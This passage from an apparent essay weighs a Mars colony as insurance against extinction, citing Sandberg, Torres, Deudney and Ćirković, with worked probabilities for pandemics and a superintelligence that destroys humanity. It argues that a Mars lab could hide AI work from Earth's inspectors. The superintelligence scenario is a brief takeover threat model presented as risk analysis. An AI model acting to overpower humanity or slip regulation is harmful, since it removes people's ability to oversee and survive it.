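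Sandberg's defence of space refuges is cautious. He agrees that shelters on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars, and he isn't sure that space gives the most protection for the money. But he thinks Mars is naturally well isolated, because ships act as quarantines, communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. He also argues that a refuge could help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, just as nobody a century ago listed nuclear weapons or designer pathogens among the threats.

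Another advantage of a Mars city is that people would already be living there when the disaster started. A bunker is useless in a fast pandemic if the people meant to shelter in it are still at work, and it is hard to persuade anyone to spend years underground as a precaution. Settlers would go to Mars for adventure, money or politics, and would stay isolated whether or not they thought about extinction.

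The decision depends on how much Mars adds once the cheaper refuges exist. Suppose that shelters and islands would save some people in 60 percent of the pandemics that would otherwise kill everyone on Earth. If their success were independent of the colony's, Mars would add 0.32 points in the pandemic row instead of 0.80. The real figure is probably lower, because the two are not independent. Another commenter on Sandberg's post argues that anyone able to kill the people in every bunker and submarine could probably kill the colonists on Mars too.

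Earth refuges would do almost nothing against an expanding superintelligence, so they could not replace nearly all of the small protection that Mars offers in that case. But prevention may still be a better use of money. Reducing the chance of such an AI from 10 percent to 9 percent would lower the risk by one percentage point, compared with 0.6 points for the whole Mars city in the example. It would also save the people on Earth, which the colony could not do.

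Sandberg notes that measures of this kind usually protect against only one danger, while a refuge protects against many. A commenter adds that the two approaches overlap, because sealed habitats designed for Mars would also make good shelters on Earth. A company could develop these habitats without sending a million people to Mars.

### Whether settlement adds risk

The insurance calculation assumes the colony is harmless, which several critics dispute. Émile Torres, who published as Phil Torres at the time, argued in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that settlements would diverge culturally and biologically and come to distrust one another. No government could police them over such distances, so each would have reason to arm itself and perhaps to strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), partly because the technology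 for deflecting asteroids away from a planet could also direct them towards it. Deliberate impacts could then become far more likely than natural ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Mars Attacks* (2025) raises a more immediate concern, that Musk's project could upset international cooperation in space.

*The nutshell kings* (Ćirković, 2022) is a long, discourteous attack on these critics. Ćirković accuses Torres of relying on science fiction, such as galaxy-destroying weapons, and thinks it arrogant to lecture people of the distant future about how they will behave. He also objects that much of the worry about future suffering depends on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than anything else, which few philosophers hold. Above all, he points out that people can already ruin their only planet with existing weapons, and that this threat will remain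 as long as they have just one.

Ćirković is right that predictions about galactic wars are too speculative to decide anything now. But he accepts that smaller weapons could be used in a war between planets. His reply also does little to address the more immediate concern about AI, because a dangerous AI laboratory on Mars would need no more exotic technology than the city itself requires.

A Mars colony would also be hard to regulate. If governments on Earth agreed to stop developing superintelligence, their inspectors would have to wait for a launch window and then travel for months to reach Mars, so a laboratory there would have plenty of time to hide its work. Garrett wants both strict global rules for AI and a civilization on several planets, but expects some nations to bend the rules even on Earth, and a second planet would make that easier.

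If ten developers on Earth each had a 1 percent chance of building a superintelligence that destroyed humanity, the total chance would be about 9.6 percent. An eleventh developer on Mars would raise it to about 10.5 percent. That 0.9-point increase is larger than the city's 0.6-point benefit, so in this example settlement would make humanity less safe overall. If all ten developers on Earth had stopped, the whole risk would come from the one on Mars.

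A Mars colony is unlikely to become another developer of advanced AI soon, because a young colony would have neither the chips nor the power to compete with laboratories on Earth. While Mars imports its processors, governments can limit what anyone trains there by restricting exports. They would lose that control once the colonists could make advanced chips themselves, an ability the colonists would also need to keep a modern city running without Earth.
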